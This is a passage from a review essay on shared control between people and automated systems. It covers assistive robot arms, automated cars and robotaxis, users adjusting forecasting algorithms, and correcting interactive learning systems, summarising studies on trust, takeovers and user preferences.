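| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32 | 36 |

All three ways of sharing control did far better on the real arm than either the person or the robot alone, but on the simulated arm, blending was no better than manual control. One simulated task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the robot's, and with *α* fixed at 0.5 the user had to work against the robot throughout that movement.

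Participants' preferences followed a similar pattern. In simulation, 13 of the 14 ranked first either cosine or takeover, the two modes that obey a user who pushes against the robot. On the real arm, 6 of 13 ranked takeover first, more than any other mode, and none ranked manual control first. Perhaps these users did not mind the robot steering much of the time as long as it gave way when they objected. That would fit Collier and colleagues' result on the angle, since takeover keeps the angle at zero whenever the user is steering.

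It also matters whether users can tell which goal the robot is acting on. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people from a university campus sort and shelve objects with an arm that inferred the goal from their joystick movements and from camera images. Some versions displayed or announced the inferred object. With this feedback, the robot's estimate matched the user's intention more closely and users made fewer corrections. In each of the two tasks, 88% of participants preferred a version with feedback. Assistance without feedback was no more popular than manual control, and each was preferred by between 4% and 8% of participants.

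### Users with spinal cord injuries and other disabilities

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, a three-week study by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that disabled users prefer manual control. Ten people with spinal cord injuries in the neck practised for one or two hours a week, using a robot arm to fetch six household objects from two shelves. On average they were 41 years old and had been injured almost 17 years earlier. The researchers randomly assigned each person to manual or autonomous control, so no participant compared the two.

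In *Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients* (Kim, 2009), the manual group had 18 buttons for moving and turning the gripper. The autonomous group used a few buttons to centre the camera on an object and then started the grasp with one click.

The autonomous group worked faster over the three weeks as a whole, but the manual group improved a great deal with practice. By the end, as Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, report, the two groups took about as long as each other, though the autonomous group needed much less effort. Participants then completed a questionnaire on how the arm affected their lives, with scores from −3 to +3:

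| Average score | Manual group | Autonomous group |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| Adaptability | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| Self-esteem | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Overall | 2.19 | 2.00 |

The overall difference of 0.19 is small compared with the standard deviation within the autonomous group (0.67), and the autonomous group scored higher on self-esteem. Later papers disagree about what the study found. One reports significantly higher satisfaction with manual control, while Kronhardt and colleagues report no significant difference. The second description is safer because the study had only ten participants. The study does show that saving people effort did not make them noticeably happier with the arm, which is surprising because most of them could not pick up any of the objects without help.

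In the autonomous group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group the relationship was weak (−0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate their own poor performance better than the machine's. The groups were tiny, but the idea is plausible because manual users who fumble can expect to improve, as the manual group did, whereas someone watching an autonomous arm fumble can do little about it. In interviews afterwards, users said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but also liked being in charge during manual control.

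Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, asked users how much automation they wanted. At a trade fair for rehabilitation and care in Düsseldorf, 24 wheelchair users guided a robot arm to take objects off a shelf and put them in a basket. All but one had limited or no use of their arms and hands. Smart glasses showed movements the system suggested, and the user moved the robot arm along one of them with a joystick, buttons or head movements.

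All the participants managed the task. The researchers then asked them what level of automation they preferred, from 0 (entirely manual) to 10 (entirely automatic). The most common answer was 5, most other answers were lower, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants said they wanted to stay independent of technical devices, though they agreed that some automation was useful or even essential to them.

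These answers came from people who had just used a system in the middle of the scale and had not tried a fully automatic one at the fair. People unsure of their preference might also choose the middle by default, as some of Collier and colleagues' participants may have done with the dial. The absence of high answers is harder to explain this way and probably reflects a real reluctance to hand over control completely.

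Zhou and colleagues also tested a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia in his own home. He used his shoulders to move large joysticks and had a lot of experience with robot arms. With assistance, he finished 17% faster in simulation and about 16% faster on the real arm, and he succeeded at least as often as without it. Yet he ranked manual control first in both settings. On the real arm, he rated its workload at 27.5 out of 100, compared with 37 to 44 for the assisted modes.

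### Is it a mistake to prefer the slower mode?

Users may choose a robot arm mode that takes longer and tires them more because they care about more than moving a cup from a shelf to a table. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, argue that measures of time and energy leave out things such as comfort and independence, and that probably no formula can capture everything a person cares about. They proposed letting users optimise the amount of help themselves.

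Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, asked for "more" or "a little less" help between tasks, and an operator adjusted how much the robot arm helped. All of them settled on a level they liked. According to Collier and colleagues, some kept more control than was best for performance, even after trying the best-performing setting. That is fairly good evidence that these users had not simply overlooked a better option.

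Disabled users also have a particular reason to want control over how much help they get. Kronhardt and colleagues point out that robotics mostly aims to make robots more autonomous, whereas an assistive arm is supposed to make its user more autonomous. They credit Kim's team with suggesting that an arm that acts alone feels like one more outside helper to depend on. Someone who already depends on caregivers for meals may value the arm largely because it lets them steer the fork themselves.

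A user's preference can still be mistaken by her own standards. She might steer by hand because she wrongly believes it is faster, or because she has not practised with the assistance. Zhou and colleagues gave their home user no training in the assisted modes, and he had years of experience with manual ones, so his ranking of the modes might have changed with time. To avoid such mistakes, users could try each mode for long enough to learn it and see their results before they choose.

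The case for deferring to the user is weaker when someone else would be harmed by a mistake. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 adults under 35 about imaginary household robots. Most were happy for a robot to water the plants on its own, but they overwhelmingly wanted to steer it themselves when it prepared a snack for a child with allergies. That is sensible unless the robot is more reliable than the user, in which case preserving the user's sense of control puts the child at risk.

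The same survey suggests that users may not have to steer a robot to feel in control. On a five-point scale, the researchers' model predicts a sense of agency of 3.4 for a robot that the user steers, 1.5 for an autonomous robot programmed by its manufacturer, and 2.5 for an autonomous robot that has learned the task from the user's own demonstrations. These figures come from people imagining robots they had never used, so they at best justify testing the idea on real ones.

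It is unclear how far these findings apply to the people who would rely on such arms. People recruited on campuses or through local flyers reacted most warmly to assistance, while people with disabilities were the most reserved. Disability might explain the difference, but so could experience, since Zhou and colleagues' home user was far better at manual control than their other participants. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that disabled and non-disabled people experience the same controls differently. They add that few studies include people with severe disabilities because they are hard to recruit and often need help with transport.

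It is hard to predict whether disabled users would choose more help than students do, or less. A person who gets tired after ten minutes with a joystick has more reason to accept help, but she may also control less of the rest of her day and so want to keep control of the arm. Gopinath and colleagues note that users' abilities may decline with a degenerative disease or improve with rehabilitation, so a level of help that suits someone now may not suit her later. A dial would let her adjust it herself, but Collier and colleagues watched people use one for only eight attempts, and even the spinal-cord-injury study lasted only three weeks.

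## Drivers and passengers who direct an automated car

Someone steering a robot arm can usually let go of the joystick to think, but an automated car keeps moving, so people who want to intervene may have only a second or two. Their options also depend on their role. A supervising driver watches the road and takes the wheel or pedals if the car seems about to make a mistake. A driver who directs manoeuvres tells the car, for example, to stop by the next shop, and the car does the steering. A robotaxi passenger can at most state preferences or have the car stop.

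Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, at Uppsala University, studied how much control drivers would hand over to an automated car in *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025). In their online study, 206 licensed drivers looked at AI-generated pictures of the view over a dashboard and read what was happening, but did not drive. In one scenario, another car cut in at an unsafe distance on a busy highway. In the other, the automated car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty street because of a school hidden behind trees. Each time, participants chose what they would do, from taking over to letting the car continue. The researchers converted these choices into levels of automation from 0 to 3 and calculated a trust score from the statements participants agreed with.

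People who trusted the car more also handed over more control to it (a correlation of 0.58). Their trust in one story predicted their trust in the other (also 0.58), but how much control they handed over in one did not predict how much they handed over in the other. Trust seems fairly stable, while the control people hand over depends heavily on the situation. People with more negative attitudes to automated cars trusted the car less (−0.58) and handed over less control (−0.37). People's own driving errors and risk-taking had no clear relationship with either trust or the control they handed over.

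Tanevska and colleagues conclude that the situation most influenced the level of autonomy participants chose, and that trust depended on both the situation and how much information the dashboard displayed. Their analysis was preliminary, though, and they do not report the size of these effects. Because participants chose the level themselves, the study cannot show whether more autonomy raises or lowers trust. Several of the fourteen people who added comments worried more about other drivers than about the car, so they might take over even from a car they trust.

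### How a takeover affects trust

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, studied individual decisions to take over, again with imagined driving. They showed 100 people online videos from the driver's seat of a simulated car as it approached a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Participants chose whether to take over, and the next video showed either the car or a human driver handling the incident, depending on their choice. After each of the nine incidents, they rated their trust from 1 to 7.

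Trust tended to rise when people let the car handle an incident, and to stay the same or fall when they took over. Lower trust and riskier incidents both made a takeover more likely. People took over most often for pedestrians and least often for trucks.

These two effects can keep a distrustful driver distrustful. Someone who takes over sees a human deal with the pedestrian and does not find out what the car would have done. The car handled everything safely in these videos, so every takeover was unnecessary, though participants did not know that. For ethical reasons, the researchers showed no crashes or near-crashes, so the experiment did not measure how far trust falls after a failure.

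They also tested 22 people in a moving driving simulator. Half met the truck first, then the obstacle and finally the pedestrian, while the other half met them in the opposite order. Those who met the truck first took over less often and generally trusted the car more. In the other group, average trust dropped sharply at the first incident and then recovered slowly. With 11 people in each group, this is limited evidence, but it suggests that a driver's early experiences affect how often she intervenes later.

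### The cost of an unnecessary takeover

Even if the driver would have stopped for the pedestrian just as well as the car, taking over takes some effort and deprives her of a chance to learn what the car can do. It can also be dangerous. Zhang, You and colleagues note in *Find My Friend* (2024) that drivers too can fall out of the loop and then respond late. A driver who grabs the wheel halfway through a correct swerve may steer back towards the obstacle and so spoil a correct output, in the terms used earlier for corrections.

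Sheng and colleagues put numbers on this trade-off to plan their routes. They gave the car 3 points for stopping safely for a pedestrian, −9 for failing to, and 0 if the driver took over. More generally, if a safe outcome without a takeover is worth *g*, a failure costs *L* and the car fails with probability *f*, taking over is better when

*f* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If a safe stop earns 3 points and striking a pedestrian loses 9, the driver should take over only if she thinks the car has more than a 25% chance of failing. That threshold is far too high when a pedestrian's life is at stake, because under this scoring three safe stops make up for one person struck. If striking a pedestrian were a million times as bad as a safe stop is good, the threshold would be about one in a million. The scoring also leaves out the risk of manual driving. A takeover improves safety only if the driver's chance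 of failing, including any danger from the handover itself, is lower than the car's at that moment.

Their model of takeover decisions uses the same points and has a related flaw. For an oncoming truck, it gives 1 point for success and none for failure. It therefore predicts takeovers at least 27% of the time, however much the driver trusts the car, but nobody in the simulator took over for the truck.

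### When the driver has to intervene

Drivers have to take over when the automation fails without warning. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of keeping them ready to do so. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. The simulated car kept to 50 km/h, so participants controlled only the steering. In every automated drive, the software steered towards a motorcyclist, as if it had failed to detect him, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

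In one mode, the driver and the software turned the wheel together, and the driver could feel the software's push. In the other, the software steered alone until the driver applied more than a slight force, which gave the driver full control. Once the driver had eased off for a second, the software began to take over again.

Drivers who shared the steering reacted sooner, by 1.33 standard deviations. This may partly reflect how the researchers measured reactions, since holding the wheel still while the software turned it could count as a reaction. A better measure is the safety margin, which is how close drivers came to hitting the motorcyclist. Sharing the steering improved it too, but by a smaller amount, 0.35 standard deviations.

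Drivers who reacted later tended to report feeling more in control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may give the driver a stronger sense of having done something. Drivers also felt that the car understood them less when their steering force opposed the software's. The software was following a pre-recorded path and could not understand anyone, so this feeling came only from how well the car's movements matched theirs. As with robot arms, people seem to mind the machine's contribution mostly when it opposes their own.

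George and colleagues warned participants that the system might cause collisions, and it then failed in every automated drive. Real drivers may go months without a failure and would probably react more slowly, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

Drivers on real roads sometimes feel safe because they can intervene. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 people who used a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which requires constant supervision. In 28 remarks about safety, drivers said the car had not braked as they wanted. They felt unsafe in 21 of these cases and safe in seven. In one of the seven, the driver explained that he almost always kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. The interviewees had chosen to test an unfinished system, so they were probably more tolerant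 than most drivers.

### Choosing a manoeuvre and leaving the driving to the car

Drivers can change an automated car's plans without taking over if they can tell it where to go. Zhang and colleagues, at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and elsewhere, tested this in a simulator with a car that searched the pavement for the driver's friend. In one experiment, the driver spotted the friend first and either took over and parked by hand or pressed a button to make the car park itself. In another, the car spotted the friend first and either waited for the driver's approval or drove to the friend automatically.

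Participants used each arrangement with three different displays. The simplest showed that the car was scanning pedestrians. A fuller one marked which pedestrians matched the friend, and the fullest added how closely each matched and when the car would arrive.

| | Driver finds the friend | Car finds the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 31 |
| Comparison | Command instead of takeover | Automatic instead of approval |
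| Effect of more automation on workload | Less visual demand and time pressure | Less visual demand and stress |
| Effect of more automation on trust | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Effect of more automation on satisfaction | Higher | No clear difference |
| Effect of the fullest display on trust | Higher | Higher |
| Effect of the fullest display on satisfaction | Higher | No clear difference |

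The fullest display also reduced workload, although it gave drivers more to look at. One participant explained that with a simple scanning frame he would still have checked the pedestrians himself. (The statistics for the first experiment imply 31 participants rather than 28, so the paper seems to contain an error.)

Zhang and colleagues recommend fully automatic driving with the fullest display. Their results support the display more strongly than the automation, because the car never drove to the wrong person. Approving its choice took the driver some effort and could not prevent any mistakes. One participant wanted to approve the destination because the car might misidentify someone, while another found the idea of being asked bothersome. The researchers did not test whether the display made people trust the car too much. That test would also require a car that was sometimes wrong.

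### Changing how the car drives

Drivers may also want to change the car's driving style, for example by making it brake earlier before a bend. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, most of them at Porsche, tested a system that controls only speed. Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove a winding 4.5 km road in a moving simulator. They could correct the car by using the pedals or changing its set speed.

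Drivers first used a fixed system, which did not store their corrections, and then one that learned from them after each drive. When a driver had corrected the speed with the pedals, the learning system applied the correction up to three seconds earlier the next time, to allow for the driver's reaction time. It then averaged the driver's speed with its own, because people tend to overcorrect. When a driver had changed the set speed, the system copied the change without adjusting it.

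| Average result | Fixed system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with any correction active | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share of time using the pedals to correct | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with speeds (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |

These drivers used their control far more than the operators who found a preferred level of automation and stayed there, perhaps because pressing a pedal takes little effort and has an immediate effect. The fall in total corrections overstates the benefit of learning. A changed set speed counted as a correction for as long as it lasted, but not when the learning system carried it over. Pedal use is a fairer comparison, and it still fell by almost half. But all participants used the fixed system first, so practice may have contributed to the drop.

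Schwager and colleagues did not measure trust or safety. Drivers' corrections do not necessarily make the car safer, because the learning system could exceed the speed limit if the driver had done so, while the original, fixed system always kept to it. Many participants wanted the car to explain its choices, and several rated the fixed system higher overall for this reason, even though they preferred the learning system's speeds. Some were also annoyed when the learning system learned an accidental correction that was then hard to undo.

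In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) had 14 people drive a simulated highway by hand and then adjust an automated car's style on a screen. The automated car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had and kept larger gaps, which suggests that people do not simply want a car that drives as they do. It also stayed closer to the centre of the lane, but lane position was not one of the settings the researchers list, so this probably reflects the software more than anyone's choice. The researchers did not measure trust, and because they encouraged participants to explore the settings, the study does not show how often people would change them on an ordinary journey.

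### Robotaxi passengers

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities and took 22 rides themselves. The interviewees were aged 19 to 29 and had taken from one ride to more than 100. Some felt anxious about having less control, while others felt safer than with a human driver because the cars were cautious and obeyed the law.

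Passengers could also feel agency without driving. They described feelings of freedom and ownership, and found it easier to do personal things without a driver present. They were less happy with overcautious driving, fixed places for getting in and out, and not knowing what to do in an emergency. They wanted emergency support and some choice of driving style, but the interviews cannot show whether they would use such controls or trust the car more if they had them.

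Deng and He cite earlier research in which night-time passengers' trust depended more on a sense of control over the ride, while daytime passengers cared more about comfort. An emergency stop button might therefore reassure people who never press it, much as air traffic controllers could value a switch they rarely used. Pressing it could also cause accidents, since a passenger who has been reading knows even less than a supervising driver about what is behind the car. A button that made the car pull over at the next safe place would avoid some of that danger, but would help less if a passenger had correctly seen that the car was about to hit something.

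## Forecasters who may change an algorithm's answer

A forecaster usually has more time to decide than someone in a moving car, and can often ignore the algorithm. An admissions officer whose software predicts applicants' exam results might accept a prediction, change it or never open the program. Many professionals don't use algorithms at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions, although decades of research in many fields have found that statistical formulas forecast better than people.

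Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 specifically for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them. In their experiments, most participants chose the algorithm's forecasts if they knew nothing about its performance. Those who had watched it make forecasts, and so knew it was imperfect, were much more likely to choose a human's, even if they recognised that the algorithm had done better. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that others have cited the 2015 paper as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general.

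In an earlier draft of the 2016 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues suggest a reason for the aversion. People tend to think algorithms weigh information more consistently, but humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. Someone who believes this might accept that the algorithm is better on average but still expect it to be wrong about the applicant she is assessing. If so, letting her change that one forecast might persuade her to use the algorithm for the rest.

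### How much freedom people needed

Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in three experiments with the same task. Participants estimated the percentile ranks of real American high-school students on a standardised maths test (a student at the 70th percentile did better than 70% of the others). They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and how many friends were not going to college. A statistical model made its own estimates from the same nine facts. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

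In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory made 20 forecasts each. They earned a $5 bonus if their average error was 5 percentiles or less, $1 less for each further 5 percentiles, and nothing if it was more than 25. One group had to choose at the start between using the model's forecasts unchanged and making their own without seeing the model's. Two other groups had the same choice, except that they could make limited changes to the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. A fourth group did not have to choose, because they saw all the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked.

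The second experiment tested how tight the limit could be, with 816 online workers and a maximum bonus of 50 cents.

| What people could change if they chose the model | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | – |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
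| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts only slightly chose to use it nearly as often as people who could adjust them a lot. A change of two percentiles cannot do much to correct a model that is off by 17.5, and people with this limit changed the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but cared little about how much. Alternatively, an adjustable model may have looked like a compromise to people who disliked choosing between the model's forecasts and their own.

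In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than those who could not. The researchers attribute this to more of them choosing to use the model, since people who chose not to use it were much more likely to make very large errors.

The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further experiment, the researchers offered some participants the forecasts of another person, described as just as inaccurate as the model. Being able to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who used the algorithm's from 46% to 69%. People who rejected the algorithm in this task seem to have preferred their own judgement rather than another person's advice, which was even less popular.

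### After people learn how wrong the forecasts were

In the first two experiments, participants chose before they had used the model. The third tested whether people would keep using the model after trying it. For ten forecasts, half of the 818 online participants had to use the model's answers unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. They then rated their satisfaction, learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts. The options were the model unchanged, their own forecasts, or an adjustable version of the model.

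People who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process than those who could not, and limiting their changes did not affect their satisfaction. After learning the average error, more than 80% of each group chose to keep using the model in some form. Among people who had been able to adjust it, 30% now chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had at first been forced to use it unchanged.

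Those who had been able to adjust the model also had more confidence in its forecasts relative to their own, which is the closest these experiments come to measuring trust. But the other group had made no forecasts in the first round, so they had not seen how badly they would do. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why that group favoured their own judgement.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
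|---|---|
| Model, adjustable by up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, freely adjustable | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. People chose their own methods, so the rows may also include different kinds of people. The evidence that a limit helps is stronger, because the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered an adjustable version with or without one, and those offered the limited version made smaller errors overall.

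### Choosing between an algorithm and an equally accurate person

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same task, but their 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, with no option to forecast entirely by themselves. The researchers had selected the other person's forecasts to be within two percentiles of the model's, and participants knew that the two sources were equally accurate on average. They made this choice four times, before each block of five forecasts.

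In the delegation group (108 people), the chosen forecast counted as the participant's answer. The other 184 people saw the forecast and could change it as much as they liked.

| | Delegation | Free adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimates (out of 100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error (percentiles) | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Most people preferred the algorithm even when they could not change its answers, and letting them change the answers raised that share by 7 percentage points. The ability to make changes also increased their confidence in their estimates but made the estimates slightly less accurate. If their trust were calibrated, their confidence would have fallen with their accuracy.

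Participants changed 63% of the algorithm's forecasts, even though the answer box already contained the recommended number. They changed 60% of the least accurate quarter of forecasts, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others. When they did change one of the least accurate forecasts, they also changed it by less (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake".

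That is a fair description of the result, but carelessness may explain little of it. The participants had the same nine facts as the model. The model's large errors usually occur because a student's score doesn't fit those facts, and participants couldn't have seen this on the screen. A teacher who knew that the student had been ill on the day of the test might have caught the error. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which large adjustments sometimes improved accuracy because the forecasters had important information that the algorithm lacked. The result may also depend on the particular profiles used, since everyone in Sele and Chugunova's experiment saw the same 20 and the worst quarter consisted of about five students.

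People may change an algorithm's answers much less often outside the laboratory. In Catalonia, a program called RisCanvi assesses the risk that prison inmates will reoffend, and staff can confirm or modify its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a finding that staff agree with the program 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. The 18% figure could be low simply because reoffending is rare, so it does not prove that staff should overrule the program more often. But if staff change only about 3% of assessments, they cannot affect overall accuracy much.

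### When adjustment helps and when it harms

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts made the forecasts they submitted more accurate in the first two experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, but less accurate in Sele and Chugunova's. The results are compatible because the people who could not adjust the forecasts behaved differently. In the earlier experiments, more than half of them chose not to use the model and made worse forecasts on their own. In the later one, they could not refuse the model, so they submitted its forecasts or equally good ones.

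The third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues supports this explanation. In the first round, everyone had to use the model, and people who adjusted its forecasts freely made larger errors than those who could not change them, as in Zurich.

Some of the figures above can be combined into a rough example. Suppose the model's average error is 18.2 percentiles and people working alone are off by 24.5, as in the second round of that experiment. Suppose adjustments add 0.6 to the model's error, as in Sele and Chugunova's, which makes it 18.8. Finally, suppose 47% of people accept a model they cannot change and 71% accept an adjustable one, as in the second experiment. If people are free to refuse the model, the average errors are

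fixed model: 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5

adjustable model: 0.71 × 18.8 + 0.29 × 24.5 = 20.5

| | Fixed model | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|
| People may refuse the model | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| Everyone has to use the model | 18.2 | 18.8 |

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts reduces the average error by about one percentile compared with letting them choose only whether to use the model, but increases it by 0.6 percentiles compared with always using the model's forecasts unchanged. In the first case, allowing adjustment is worthwhile as long as it raises the share of people who use the model from 47% to at least 52%.

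That threshold depends heavily on how much the adjustments worsen the forecasts. People who adjusted freely in the second round of the third experiment had an average error of 20.25. With an error that large, uptake would have to reach 70% to break even, and almost all of the benefit would disappear.

A tight limit on changes is much safer. People who could change forecasts by up to 2 percentiles changed them by 1.33 on average, so even if every change was in the wrong direction, they added at most 1.33 to the model's average error. With 68% uptake, the overall error would be at most 21.1, still below the 21.5 for the fixed model.

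An employer could instead require everyone to use the model unchanged, which would give an average error of 18.2 in this example. That is probably the best policy for accuracy if the employer can enforce it and the staff have no useful information beyond what the model uses. But Dietvorst and colleagues warn that employees may become dissatisfied or push for a change. Their third experiment provides some support for this, since people who had to use the model unchanged were less satisfied and seldom chose to use it that way again.

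### Replications, and control over the algorithm itself

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a different task. It asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. The average was 190 bicycles, and the model was typically off by about 80. When people could not change the model's predictions, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% when they could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. The average error was 128 bicycles when people could not change the predictions and 110 when they could.

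A third group saw every prediction and could change it freely. Their average error was 100, the lowest of the three groups, but they had no option to work without the model's predictions. They would probably have done better still if they had left the predictions unchanged. However, 68 participants did beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed half the participants graphs of how the model used each piece of information. The graphs made no clear difference to whether people chose the model (64% with them and 60% without). Errors were slightly smaller with the graphs, but the researchers estimate they would have needed more than 1,000 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence for giving people some control than against giving them explanations.

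People can also shape the algorithm (process control) instead of adjusting its answers (outcome control). *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) compares the two in online experiments. The experiments only partly confirmed earlier findings on outcome control, and the paper reports problems in reproducing them. For process control, letting people choose which algorithm to train reduced aversion, but letting them change the information it used did not. Having both kinds of control made people no more willing to use the algorithm than having only one.

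We would expect the last result if people want some control but care little about how much. The result for changing the information is harder to explain this way, because deciding what an algorithm should consider seems like at least as much control as moving its answer by two percentiles. Perhaps people need to feel that they could prevent a particular mistake, or perhaps the effect of control is less reliable than the first experiments suggested.

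Process control could be better for accuracy, because people who helped set up a model may feel less need to alter its individual forecasts. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites evidence from business forecasting that letting people choose a model or its settings can make them more satisfied and reduce their later adjustments. People are often good at avoiding the worst model, even though they do not always pick the best. Whether process control works better than a tight limit on adjustments would depend on how good the available models are, since choosing a poor one would affect every forecast.

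### Evidence from other tasks

The model in the maths-test experiments was better than people working alone. In such cases, a person and an AI together tend to do worse than the AI alone, according to the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The combination fell short of the AI by an average of 0.54 (Hedges' *g*) in these cases, but beat both by 0.46 when the person alone was better than the AI. Like Sele and Chugunova's comparison, these averages assume that people let the AI work alone, so they don't account for people who would have refused to use it.

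The kind of task mattered too. When people chose between a fixed set of options, combinations of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did better by 0.19, but this result came from only 34 of the 370 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly change how combinations compared with the better of the two.

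Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better, instead of having the person and the AI both make the whole decision. Only three of their 106 experiments assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. Their 2026 analysis of generative AI provides more support. In that analysis, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two. The experiments differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not have caused the improvement. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the average gain may be too high.

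People might also make better corrections if they could learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis told participants the correct answers in any condition. When people received explanations without the answers, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or AI alone by 0.31. When people received both, combinations did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range for this figure includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so feedback may not have caused the difference.

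Sele and Chugunova gave no feedback during their experiment, because decision-makers often don't find out promptly whether a forecast was right. Their participants therefore couldn't discover that their changes were making the forecasts worse. But feedback also exposes the algorithm's errors, which put people off it in the 2015 experiments. Letting people adjust its answers could ease this problem. In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people kept using the model after learning how far off the forecasts had been, if they had the option to adjust it.

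How people receive the AI's input may also matter. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who collaborated with a language model did 16 to 24 percentage points better than they did alone, and they improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, human-AI combinations gained nothing when the advice was wrong. The paper calls the first result synergy, but its only baseline is people working alone. The two datasets may also differ in other ways, so collaboration may not explain the different results. If it does, people who can question an algorithm about its forecast may catch errors that they would miss if they could only change the number.

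## People who correct a learning system's mistakes

In interactive machine learning, a user's correction should also improve the system's later answers, whereas a forecaster who changes an algorithm's answer fixes only that forecast. The user corrects an output or marks which features of the input are relevant, and the system updates its model to match. For example, someone might move a misfiled email to the right folder so that the program files similar emails correctly in future. Users are well placed to give such feedback because they notice when a system that used to work well starts to fail.

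Correcting an answer and marking a feature can have very different effects. Suppose a program decides whether a passage comes from a computer science or a history textbook by comparing how common each word is in the two subjects. The passage contains "compiler", which is 8 times as common in computer science, and "architecture", which the program wrongly takes to be 16 times as common in history. If the two subjects are equally likely beforehand and no other words matter, the program's odds are 16 to 8, or 2 to 1, in favour of history.

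If the user changed the answer to computer science, the program would add the passage to its examples and recalculate how common each word is, but one passage among hundreds would barely change the figures. She could instead mark "architecture" as irrelevant. The odds would then be 8 to 1 in favour of computer science, and the word would no longer cause errors in other passages.

### What research on teams suggests

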